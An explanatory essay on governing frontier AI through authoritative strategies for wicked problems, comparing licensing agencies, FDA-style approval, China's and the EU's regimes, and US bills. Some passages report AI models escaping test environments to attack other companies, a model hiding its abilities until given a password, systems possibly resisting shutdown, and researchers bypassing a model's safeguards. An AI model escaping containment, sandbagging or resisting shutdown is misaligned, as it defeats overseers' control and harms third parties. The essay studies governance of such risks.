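# Authoritative strategies for wicked problems, applied to frontier AI

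## What a wicked problem is, and what it means to let a few people decide it

A wicked problem is one where people disagree about what is wrong and how to fix it, and where no test can show that it has been solved. Poverty and climate change are the usual examples. The term comes from the study of planning and public administration, where scholars have argued since the late 1960s over what governments should do when the ordinary procedure (state the problem, gather data, pick the best solution) fails at the first step. One answer, called an authoritative strategy, is to give a few people the power to define the problem and decide what to do about it, while others agree to abide by their decisions.

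Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has become a candidate for an authoritative strategy, in which a small group decides for everyone. People who agree that these models are dangerous disagree about whether the main danger is a terrorist with expert help, a system that nobody can control, mass unemployment, or the power of the companies that train the models (the developers), so they want different things done. The groups that might decide include an agency that licenses models before their release, a government institute that tests them, and the developers themselves, working under their own safety rules. How far any of them could settle the matter depends on what makes a problem wicked and what an authoritative strategy needs to work.

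### Rittel and Webber's ten features

Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, used the phrase "wicked problem" in a seminar in 1967. He and the city planner Melvin Webber gave it its standard form in 1973, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They were attacking a habit of their own profession, which treated crime or poverty much as an engineer treats a bridge. A bridge is a "tame" problem in their sense. It may be very hard, but the people working on it agree on what they are trying to do and can tell whether they have done it. Wicked problems differ in ten ways:

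1. Nobody can give a definitive statement of the problem.
2. It has no stopping rule, so nothing marks the point at which the work is done.
3. Answers to it are better or worse, never true or false.
4. No test, immediate or final, shows that an answer has worked.
5. Every attempt leaves lasting consequences, so there is no free trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible answers, or all the permitted moves.
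7. Each wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. Each one may be a symptom of another problem.
9. People can explain it in several ways, and the explanation they choose fixes the kind of answer they look for.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

These characteristics are meant to aid judgement rather than serve as a strict test of whether a problem is wicked. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) takes this point from the management literature. Some of the characteristics matter more than others when a small group will make the decisions.

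The people involved in a wicked problem don't agree on what the problem is. *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution* (Roberts, 2000) describes a rural community that is short of water. Wealthy outsiders are buying second homes there, developers want more golf courses, and residents drive farther and farther to find a house or a job. People could define the problem as housing, jobs, transport, too much growth, or the wrong kind of growth. Each definition implies its own remedy, and people push for the one that leads to the remedy they already wanted. Officials start conserving water one year and give up the next, when the weather changes.

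Wicked problems have no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation can tell when it is solved, but Rittel and Webber's planner stops because time, money or patience has run out, while the problem remains. At best, it can be solved again and again.

There is no final test of a solution to a wicked problem, because every measure has consequences for years, and some of them may outweigh whatever good it did at first. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, observes that the lack of a test follows from the lack of a definition and a stopping rule, since a final test would need both.

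Having no right to be wrong is a different kind of feature because it concerns the planner's position rather than the structure of the problem. A scientist isn't at fault if a hypothesis turns out to be false, but a planner who runs a motorway through the wrong neighbourhood has harmed the people who live there and has to answer for it.

A small group with authority can supply some of what a wicked problem lacks by announcing a definition, choosing a test, and setting a threshold below which work may go on. Its authority does not ensure that the definition is good or that the test measures the danger. The right to be wrong has to come from people outside the group, who in effect grant it when they agree to abide by the group's decisions, including the mistaken ones. They may agree readily if the group can correct an error at its next meeting, but this asks much more of them when an error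 might be permanent.

### Roberts's three questions

Roberts, a scholar of public management, built a model for choosing how to cope with a wicked problem. It is a series of questions about the people involved, whom she calls stakeholders.

The model first classifies problems by the amount of conflict over them. A problem is simple when there is little conflict, as when machinists agree that a machine has broken down and how to repair it. It is complex when people agree on the problem but not on the solution. A town may accept that its pupils are not learning but disagree over whether to spend more money, hire better teachers or hand out school vouchers. A problem is wicked when people disagree on both the problem and the solution, and the model's remaining questions apply only then.

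The next question is whether power is dispersed among the stakeholders. If a small number of them hold it, they can use an authoritative strategy. If many hold it, the strategy depends on whether they are struggling with each other for more. If they are, the strategy is competitive, and each side tries to win the right to define the problem and counts the other's gain as its own loss, as in wars and elections. If they are not, the strategy is collaborative, and the parties pool their efforts in the hope that all of them gain. Collaboration takes a great many meetings and does not guarantee agreement.

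In Roberts's model, the choice of strategy depends on whether power is concentrated. In Roberts's examples, power becomes concentrated either because many people give it up or because somebody wins it. The US Congress could not agree on which military bases to close, so it handed the decision to a committee. Admiral Hyman Rickover outlasted his rivals over many years until he controlled American nuclear technology and few people dared to question him, which moved him from a competitive strategy to an authoritative one.

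An authoritative strategy requires an identifiable small group of deciders and some basis for choosing them, such as expertise, rank, information or coercive power, the four that Roberts lists. It also requires acquiescence, meaning that those left out agree to abide by what the group decides. Coercive power is hard to reconcile with this requirement, since people who obey out of fear have hardly agreed to anything. Her examples include a chief executive who ends a dispute over company strategy, the Federal Reserve setting interest rates, and the Supreme Court ruling on reproductive rights. The last example is now a weak one. Americans are still fighting over abortion after the Court withdrew the constitutional right to it in 2022, which shows that a body can keep its formal power to decide long after its decisions have stopped settling disputes.

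The advantages Roberts gives are mostly practical. With fewer people involved, the work is simpler, quicker and less quarrelsome. Experts bring knowledge and tools that laypeople lack, and they need not spend time explaining the finer points to everyone else. Roberts puts "professional" and "objective" in quotation marks when she reports this part of the case, and adds that this is how "the argument goes".

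The first drawback she lists is that authorities can be wrong about the problem as well as the solution. In the early 1970s, General Motors executives saw mostly American cars on the roads and in the car parks around them, and concluded that foreign competition was nothing to worry about. Nuclear experts expected their plants to be safer and cheaper than they proved to be. Experts also search within their own experience, as federal analysts did when they modelled deaths from a smelter's arsenic in Tacoma but left out the jobs at stake. Finally, citizens who leave a problem to experts stop learning about it, which is bad for democracy.

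### What taming buys

Roberts calls authoritative strategies "taming strategies". They make a wicked problem manageable by reducing the number of people, views or aspects that count. In *Coping, taming or solving*, Daviter (2017) compares taming with two alternatives, "solving" and "coping". Solving means trying to involve everyone affected and coordinate every branch of government. Coping means leaving the problem in pieces, letting many bodies work on it in parallel, and relying on them to notice and correct their mistakes. According to Daviter, taming is the most widely practised of the three and has the least theory behind it.

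An authoritative strategy makes it possible to govern. Officials can limit the debate, name a responsible agency and act quickly with the instruments they already have. But they understand the problem less well, because they have set aside rival views of it without exploring them. In practice, they ask which department has usable expertise available, when they should ask what kind of knowledge the problem requires. Daviter's example is drug use. Once a government has made it a crime and assigned it to the police, arrests go up, but rising arrests are not evidence that the drug problem is getting smaller.

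Daviter does not conclude that governments should stop taming wicked problems. The alternatives also have poor records. Collaboration is often slow and prone to gridlock, and when Sweden decentralised its wildlife management and brought in more stakeholders, researchers found that the quality of deliberation got worse. Coping relies on small steps and later corrections, so it may be a bad choice where one mistake could be catastrophic and permanent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for putting frontier AI under some kind of authority. But an authority's mistakes could also be catastrophic and permanent, so the argument cannot settle the matter alone.

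When a few people decide a wicked problem, much depends on how they do it. *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy* (Roberts, 2018) separates three strategies that Roberts's earlier article had combined: trusting people in high office, trusting expert analysis, and narrowing the problem until it is manageable. Democratic governments use all three, and the strategies differ greatly.

Coercive control means that leaders impose an answer from the centre, usually after describing the problem as an emergency or a threat to national security. This can go badly, as it did in Hungary in 2020, when Viktor Orbán's government took emergency powers during the pandemic and used them to suppress criticism. But research on how Scandinavian governments responded to domestic terrorism found that agencies had to coordinate closely but did not have to curb civil rights.

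In piecemeal micro-management, officials cut the problem into projects, each with a budget and a performance indicator. Climate change, for example, becomes a seawall in one place and a stronger bridge in another. The seawall is still worth having, and small successes can win support for larger ones. But the pieces interact, and a department responsible for only one of them has little reason to notice.

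Technocratic problem-solving relies on science and evidence. In practice, experts rarely rule, although critics complain that they do. They advise ministers, who make the decisions and cite the research when it suits them. The deeper limit is that evidence cannot settle disagreements about values.

Most policies mix these forms. A licensing regime for AI would need the law's power to compel, a short list of dangers, and specialists to check for them, so it would have the weaknesses of all three.

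### Churchman's objection

The moral case against taming wicked problems is as old as the term. C. West Churchman, a management scientist at Berkeley, heard Rittel's seminar and wrote an editorial about it for *Management Science*, titled *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967). He was worried about his own field, operations research, which applies mathematical models to organisations' decisions. Its practitioners would find a workable solution to one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman wrote that this tames only the growl, so that "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites."

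He argued that people who no longer hear the growl may believe the whole beast is tame, and that letting them believe this is deception, which is especially serious when the beast is highly dangerous. He concluded that anyone who tames only part of a wicked problem does wrong.

Churchman knew how this would sound to colleagues who had been taught to attempt only what was feasible. He also foresaw their obvious defence, that the analyst can honestly tell the manager that most of the problem remains untouched. He thought this a weak answer, because a spoken caveat does little to counter the impression made by months of expensive data collection and a large computer program. He left open whether informing the manager properly means only doing enough to clear oneself legally, or whether the analyst and the manager must reach a real shared understanding of what the model leaves out.

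Taken literally, the principle would forbid nearly all public policy, since nobody can tame the whole of a wicked problem, and doing nothing also harms people. The narrower point about caveats is harder to dismiss. A government body might test an AI model for help with biological weapons and for skill at hacking, find neither above its threshold, and say clearly that it tested for nothing else. That statement would be honest, but many people would still take it to mean that the government has checked the model and that it is safe.

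### Is the risk from frontier AI wicked?

Doker, a legal scholar, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or surpass people across many domains, is a wicked problem. Doker compares AGI with each of Rittel and Webber's features in turn, and writes that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, although Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier.

The argument is strongest on definition. Researchers do not agree on what general intelligence is, even in humans. The European Union's AI Act avoids defining it and instead regulates "general-purpose" models, identified by the range of tasks they can perform. People who see AGI as an engineering problem look to advances in computing, while those who see it as an ethical problem look for ways to give the system human values, which requires someone to decide whose values to use. To illustrate irreversibility,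 Doker contrasts a far more capable system with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Users soon taught Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The more capable system might do harm that nobody could undo, and might also resist being shut down.

Doker is less convincing on the stopping rule. When Rittel and Webber wrote that wicked problems have no stopping rule, they meant that people working on one never reach a point where they can say they have finished. Doker applies the phrase largely to the technology, which might keep improving with no natural end. That is a separate claim, which could be false even if Rittel and Webber's is true.

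*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) offers better support. Alignment means making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values, and some critics of the industry want all development to stop until somebody has solved it. The paper objects that this treats alignment as something people can finish once and for all. Whether a system behaves well depends partly on where and how people use it, which changes over time. At large scale, even rare failures add up. A developer whose model passes every test in spring may therefore have to do the same work again by autumn.

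Gruetzemacher goes further and calls the main problems of AI policy "super wicked", a label political scientists coined for climate change. A super wicked problem has four additional features: time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end the problem are also causing it, and everyone prefers small benefits now to large ones later. Gruetzemacher finds all four in AGI, job losses from automation and military AI, and argues that each makes the others worse. For instance, mass unemployment might bring populists to power, with unpredictable effects on everything else.

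Some of this evidence is dated. To show that time was short, the paper cited a survey in which most experts expected AGI within 100 years, which now seems too long to suggest urgency. The third feature fits best, because the developers who say they are trying to make AI safe are also building the systems they warn about.

Roberts reports that several policy scholars think the term "wicked" is overused and has been stretched well beyond its meaning to cover anything difficult. One of them, Guy Peters, regards it as a fashion. Roberts still finds the term useful, but she sees a contradiction in how people apply it. If a problem is wicked because nobody can agree on what it is, then anyone who calls "poverty" a wicked problem has already claimed to know what the problem is. The same applies to calling AGI a wicked problem, because AGI is a technology, and people have many different problems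 with it.

In her later model, therefore, conflict over the problem and conflict over the solution can vary separately, and problems can move between categories over time. Smallpox killed people for centuries before anyone understood it. Once doctors agreed on the cause and had a vaccine, the remaining task was an enormous job of organisation, and the World Health Organization certified the disease's eradication in 1979. Daviter likewise wants scholars to stop treating wicked problems as a single type and ask in which respects a given problem is wicked.

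*AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) classifies problems as tame, contested in their values, short of knowledge, or fully wicked. The paper is about using AI on environmental problems and barely discusses dangers from AI itself, but the categories apply to those dangers fairly well. Protecting a trained model's files from thieves is close to tame, because the people in charge know what a theft would look like. Finding out whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon is mainly a problem of missing knowledge, since nearly everyone agrees on what they fear. Choosing which values a model should follow when its users disagree is a contested problem that more knowledge wouldn't settle.

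*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives an example of a fully wicked problem, which is managing AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves. It calls this task wicked because the requirements are hard to state, every attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a safeguard in advance. It treats controlling a single AI system as a separate task, on which it reports progress.

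Roberts's first question has no single answer for frontier AI, because some decisions about it are wicked and others are ordinary technical ones. An argument for or against expert authority that works for one kind may fail for the other.

### Who holds the power

The power to build frontier AI is concentrated in the few companies with enough money and computing equipment to train a model, but nobody has the power to define the problem and bind everyone to an answer. Gruetzemacher found in 2018 that no intergovernmental body was devoted to safe AGI, and that the private, charitable and academic groups working on it coordinated poorly. That evidence is old for a fast-moving field, but Doker's sketch of the rules in 2025 still shows governments taking different approaches. The European Union had a comprehensive law, Britain had declined to pass one, the United States proceeded case by case,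 and Japan relied mostly on guidelines. The second Trump administration was resisting the European law's influence outside Europe.

Roberts's condition requires a kind of power that nobody has. A developer may own one of the few machines that matter and still be unable to make anyone else accept its view of the danger. The parties also contest what power there is. Developers race each other, and so do states, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against attempting fully automated AI research under extreme competitive pressure. Applied strictly to the whole world, the model points to a competitive strategy, which is more or less what the world has.

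An authoritative strategy remains possible on a smaller scale. A government can bind the developers on its own territory, and a developer's management can bind its own staff. Rivals may also choose to hand power over, as Congress did with the bases, if deadlock is worse for them than an unwelcome decision would be. Gruetzemacher gives a reason to doubt that this will happen worldwide: all parties gain from cooperation on climate policy, whereas some do not in AI. This contrast overlooks how much oil producers could lose from climate cooperation, but the temptation to press ahead alone in AI is real. An American licensing agency could refuse a Californian developer permission to train a model, but it could not stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training the same kind of model.

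## A licensing agency: how permission would be granted, refused and withdrawn

Under a licensing regime, a developer must get a government agency's permission before training or releasing a model. A licensing agency comes closer to Roberts's authoritative strategy than any other authority a single country could set up, because the same few people would decide which dangers count, how much evidence is enough, and whether to grant permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already licenses medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

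Licensing differs from registration, though people often confuse them. A developer that registers a model tells the government that the model exists. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares this to ticking a box, whereas officials who grant a licence must first examine the case and deliberate. Some schemes called registration work like licensing. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the government weighs costs and benefits before it lets them.

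### The case for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for licensing frontier AI. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons why these models need their own rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model that is widely available. And models spread quickly, so safeguards on the original may not matter for long. A regulator that can only fine a developer afterwards is poorly equipped to handle these problems.

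One proposal would require licences for wide release, as with drugs, and possibly for training too. Some risks arise before release, because thieves can steal the model, and staff and hired testers are already using it. A developer might also never release a model, and instead use it privately to invent things it can sell. There are precedents for control before release. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and Americans who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

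An incident in July 2026 strengthened the argument for licences to cover training and testing. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the models was unreleased, so a licence that applied only to release would not have covered it.

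Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They reserved it for cases where the evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. They also warned that hasty regulation could lock in bad rules, and wanted governments to invest in standards and tests first. The evidence of danger is much stronger now, but it is harder to say whether the tests are good enough to support a licence, and that question comes up at nearly every step of the procedure.

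### One model, from plan to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed procedure, adapting the FAA's process for aircraft to an imaginary Federal AI Administration. Suppose a developer wants to train a successor to its best model.

A developer first has to report how much computation it plans to use for a model. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the model needs a licence. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and no model had reached it when *Certified Safe* was published. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but unlike most other measures, officials can estimate it before the model exists. They could also call in a model just below the threshold for review if its design was new.

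The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design and training data, gives a timetable, lists its safety measures, and shows that its data centres can resist theft. It must also forecast how well the model will perform at set points during training, with margins of error. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks all this before training starts.

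The agency can use the forecasts to notice surprises. If the half-trained model performs outside the forecast margins, the developer has to revise its predictions, and the agency can demand tighter security. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the board can halt it. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, since guessing too high commits them to security they don't need and guessing too low risks a halt. This arrangement handles unexpected abilities better than a single examination at the end of training.

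While training continues, the agency lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans tests for each one. The FAA's requirements can be very exact. A twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design is unusual, the FAA adds special conditions. It added 32 for the Airbus A380.

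*Certified Safe* does not supply a list like this for AI. It says requirements should be specific, testable and comprehensive, and gives an example or two, such as a low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias, but says a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole document. This leaves the hardest part to the agency, which would have to write the test that a wicked problem lacks. Officials could probably agree on a requirement about helping novices make biological weapons, but they would struggle to write one for dangers nobody has thought of. *Certified Safe* lists this difficulty among the problems that could prevent the scheme from working.

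The developer carries out the tests, and the agency checks them. Officials watch some experiments, repeat a sample without saying in advance which ones, and run private tests with full access to the model. The checks guard against cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. An AI developer could do something similar, since researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password.

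If the model falls short, the board can ask for more evidence. The developer can also change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask to release it in a narrower setting where the unmet requirement doesn't apply. For example, a model that only trusted employees will use may not need to meet every rule on bias. Once the board is satisfied, the agency issues a document that lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal. The agency can also require outside monitoring and a procedure for emergency shutdown.

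A developer that is refused would presumably go to court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency's own record doesn't support. This would push the agency to refuse only when it can point to a failed test, even if its experts have good reasons to worry about something they can't measure. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, warned that recent rulings might obstruct agency-led regulation. Members of the public who think the agency has approved something dangerous would usually have fewer ways to contest its decision than a refused developer would. Guha and colleagues note that reactor licensing is unusual in letting the public comment and take part in hearings.

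After release, the agency periodically retests the model with the developer, because new software built around a model can make it more capable without altering the model. The developer reports accidents and near misses, and gives notice before retraining the model to fix a fault. Inspectors visit the developer's sites, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its permission. But revocation works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls, because the agency can't recall copies once the developer has published the model's files.

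### What drug approval relies on

Politicians and AI executives who call for licensing often point to the FDA, which got much of its power from a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* recounts that the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence that drugs were safe before they could be sold. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required trials to show that drugs worked.

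Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered how well this model would transfer in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think it would suit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it in a simple form, because the product is hard to define, many of the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and several organisations share responsibility for a system between its training and its use.

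Drug regulators evaluate a particular compound, at a particular dose, for patients with a particular disease, and the compound stays the same after approval. By contrast, Guha and colleagues point out that researchers describe general-purpose models as "taskless", because developers don't build them for any one use. Crash tests are informative because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but nobody has a comparable list of what people will do with a new model. It also isn't obvious what the agency should test, since a model that can use the internet and run programs can do more than the same model in a chat window.

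Drug companies need animal data and an approved study plan before the first human trial, and then they usually run several phases with more patients in each, as the AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* describes. AI developers can copy part of this by releasing a model to small groups first. But drug trials work by counting how many patients are harmed, so a big enough trial will show if a medicine harms one patient in a hundred. An agency worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has no cases to count, and would have to reason from the model's abilities about what somebody might do with them.

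AI also lacks an agreed measure of success. According to the AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do*, weighing safety against efficacy is central to the FDA's decisions, which is why a cancer drug with terrible side effects can deserve approval. The institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* says that people don't agree on what efficacy means for AI, and that evidence of specific benefits is missing. Most proposals for licensing frontier models leave out the benefits and ask only whether a model is safe enough. An agency that did this would either refuse any model with a serious risk or guess at the benefits without including the guess in its written reasons.

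Still, part of the FDA's success doesn't depend on having a well-defined product or a clear endpoint. Companies give the agency evidence because they can't sell without its approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) emphasises this burden of proof, along with the FDA's legal right to see trial results and patient data. An AI agency with the same powers would learn a great deal about frontier models even if its standard for approval was crude. This access to evidence is probably the most useful part of the FDA model to copy, and laws that make developers disclose information can provide some of it without licences.

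### Objections and replies

Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency could keep up with changes to a model after approving it. Developers update models often, and an update can alter how a model behaves or how easily people misuse it. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay repairs, while requiring none would soon leave the licence describing a version that nobody used. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, already faces this problem. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original application, so that one approval covers them all, although using the device on a new kind of patient is excluded. This seems sensible for software that reads X-rays, but it would help less with a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what the next update will change.

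Review also takes time. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers suspected that the agency had gained speed by accepting weaker evidence. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by having officials work alongside the developer during training, so that most of the planning would be done by the time the model was finished. But its timetable assumed a new generation of models every year or two, and developers now release them considerably faster.

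The agency would need expert staff, whom governments find hard to recruit, and the number of models it must assess might grow. Licensing schemes try to keep that number small by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. But as methods improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Less than three years later, a model with 7 billion did better on a standard test. Dangerous models will eventually fall below the threshold unless the agency lowers it, which would require many more developers to get licences.

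Other thresholds also have problems. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing companies with very large numbers of users and high sales. As Guha and colleagues observe, OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so the rule would not have covered the company at the time of the release.

Licences tend to protect companies that already have them, partly because getting one can be expensive. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. *Certified Safe* considers the problem shallow. This is plausible for the frontier, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can also afford to apply for a licence, but it becomes less plausible each time the agency lowers its threshold to cover smaller models. An agency could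 therefore have a small workload and little effect on competition at first, and lose both advantages as the technology became cheaper.

Guha and colleagues also ask whether licences would target the right thing. They found ChatGPT's information about biological weapons similar to Wikipedia's, and suggested that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. The comparison is dated, because today's models can help with far more than finding facts. But the advice about laboratories and materials still holds, and supporters of licensing agree with it. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, want DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not governments license AI.

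Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the aim of restricting powerful models to a few developers. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argued that training costs would keep falling, so a government trying to stop the spread of capable models would have to police more and more people. They would rather strengthen what attackers target. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they added that restricting AI to a few developers creates single points of failure and makes society less resilient if the restrictions fail.

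Licences could provide time to strengthen defences. If an agency delays the release of the first model that can find serious flaws in common software, engineers can use the delay to repair those flaws. But this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor accepts much of their argument, because a government that licensed frontier models and did nothing else would delay the danger without reducing it. Their argument also works better for some dangers than for others. It concerns dangerous abilities reaching more and more people, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from inside a leading developer. There are few such companies, and a government can find them.

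Foreign developers are a bigger obstacle. Guha and colleagues expect them to be hard to control even if America's allies adopt similar licences, though the United States could keep unlicensed foreign models out of its market to some extent. *Certified Safe* lists the possible loss of America's lead among the five deepest problems. Research might solve some of the others, which are technical, but this one depends on what other governments do.

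### Powers that exist, and powers on paper

China already requires something close to a licence for release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company submits a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator's provincial office reviews these and tests the model, then the national office decides. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year.

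Under the technical standard behind the process, published in February 2024, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights.

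Chinese officials process hundreds of applications, which partly answers the objection about capacity. They can do so because they test for something fairly narrow. A bank of test questions can show whether a chatbot will write something politically unacceptable, but it reveals much less about whether the underlying model could help design a weapon or escape its developer's control. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered an accident in internal testing like OpenAI's.

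The European Union regulates AI models without making developers wait for permission. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in *Certified Safe*. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require safeguards. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

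The Commission may soon find out how far these powers reach. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought this exemption would protect the two companies. If they are right, the Commission, the strongest regulator of frontier AI outside China, will have no authority over one of the clearest failures so far. Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing development because of this kind of gap.

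The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, and Koonin notes that the executive order of June 2026, by its own terms, cannot be read as authority for one. The strongest proposal in Congress that year came from Senate negotiations between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to Senate aides and others close to the talks, cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic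 Risks* (2026).

A power to block is weaker than a licence, because the developer can proceed unless officials act in time. America's 1938 drug law worked this way. It gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new medicine, and if the agency did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1962 Congress tripled the time and required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold. The Senate draft would put AI roughly where drugs were in 1938, but it may not pass. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of that month that it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election.

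House members introduced two narrower bills on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Coverage would depend partly on spending on AI research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This avoids the problem with computation thresholds, though an efficient developer could still escape coverage. The bill's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed revisions in November that would add corrective orders.

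The other bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, concerns emergencies. Roll Call reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or limit a model, for instance after a loss of control. Ignoring an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which models and incidents the law covers.

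| Authority or proposal | Status | Must the developer wait for permission? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 | Yes, before public launch | Refuse registration; order corrections; suspend a service |
| European Commission | Enforcement since August 2026 | No | Evaluate models; require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; impose fines |
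| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September 2026 | No, but the government could block a release | Demand proof of reasonable steps; block certain models, subject to court challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; revisions proposed in November | No | Require audits, risk plans and incident reports; corrective orders under the revisions |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Introduced in July 2026 | No | Order a shutdown or limits in an emergency; impose daily fines |

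The American government has already taken a frontier model off the market without any of these bills. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models. Officials acted quickly, but the law they used controls which foreigners may have a technology, and it gave them no standard for deciding whether Fable 5 was safe for Americans.

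## A government testing institute: what it can find out and what it can do about it

A few days before the American government took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, its own experts on frontier models seem to have tested it. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Nobody in the federal government had a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

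CAISI is a government testing institute that examines frontier models for dangerous abilities but can't forbid their release. Britain has a larger one, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both have expertise, which Roberts lists as one of the grounds for choosing decision-makers, but neither makes the decisions. So their work matters only if the tests are good and somebody with power, or with something to protect, acts on the results.

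### Testing by invitation

An institute without legal powers can test only what a developer shows it and what anyone can buy or download. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes AISI's testing of unreleased models as voluntary, though more firmly established than the American arrangements.

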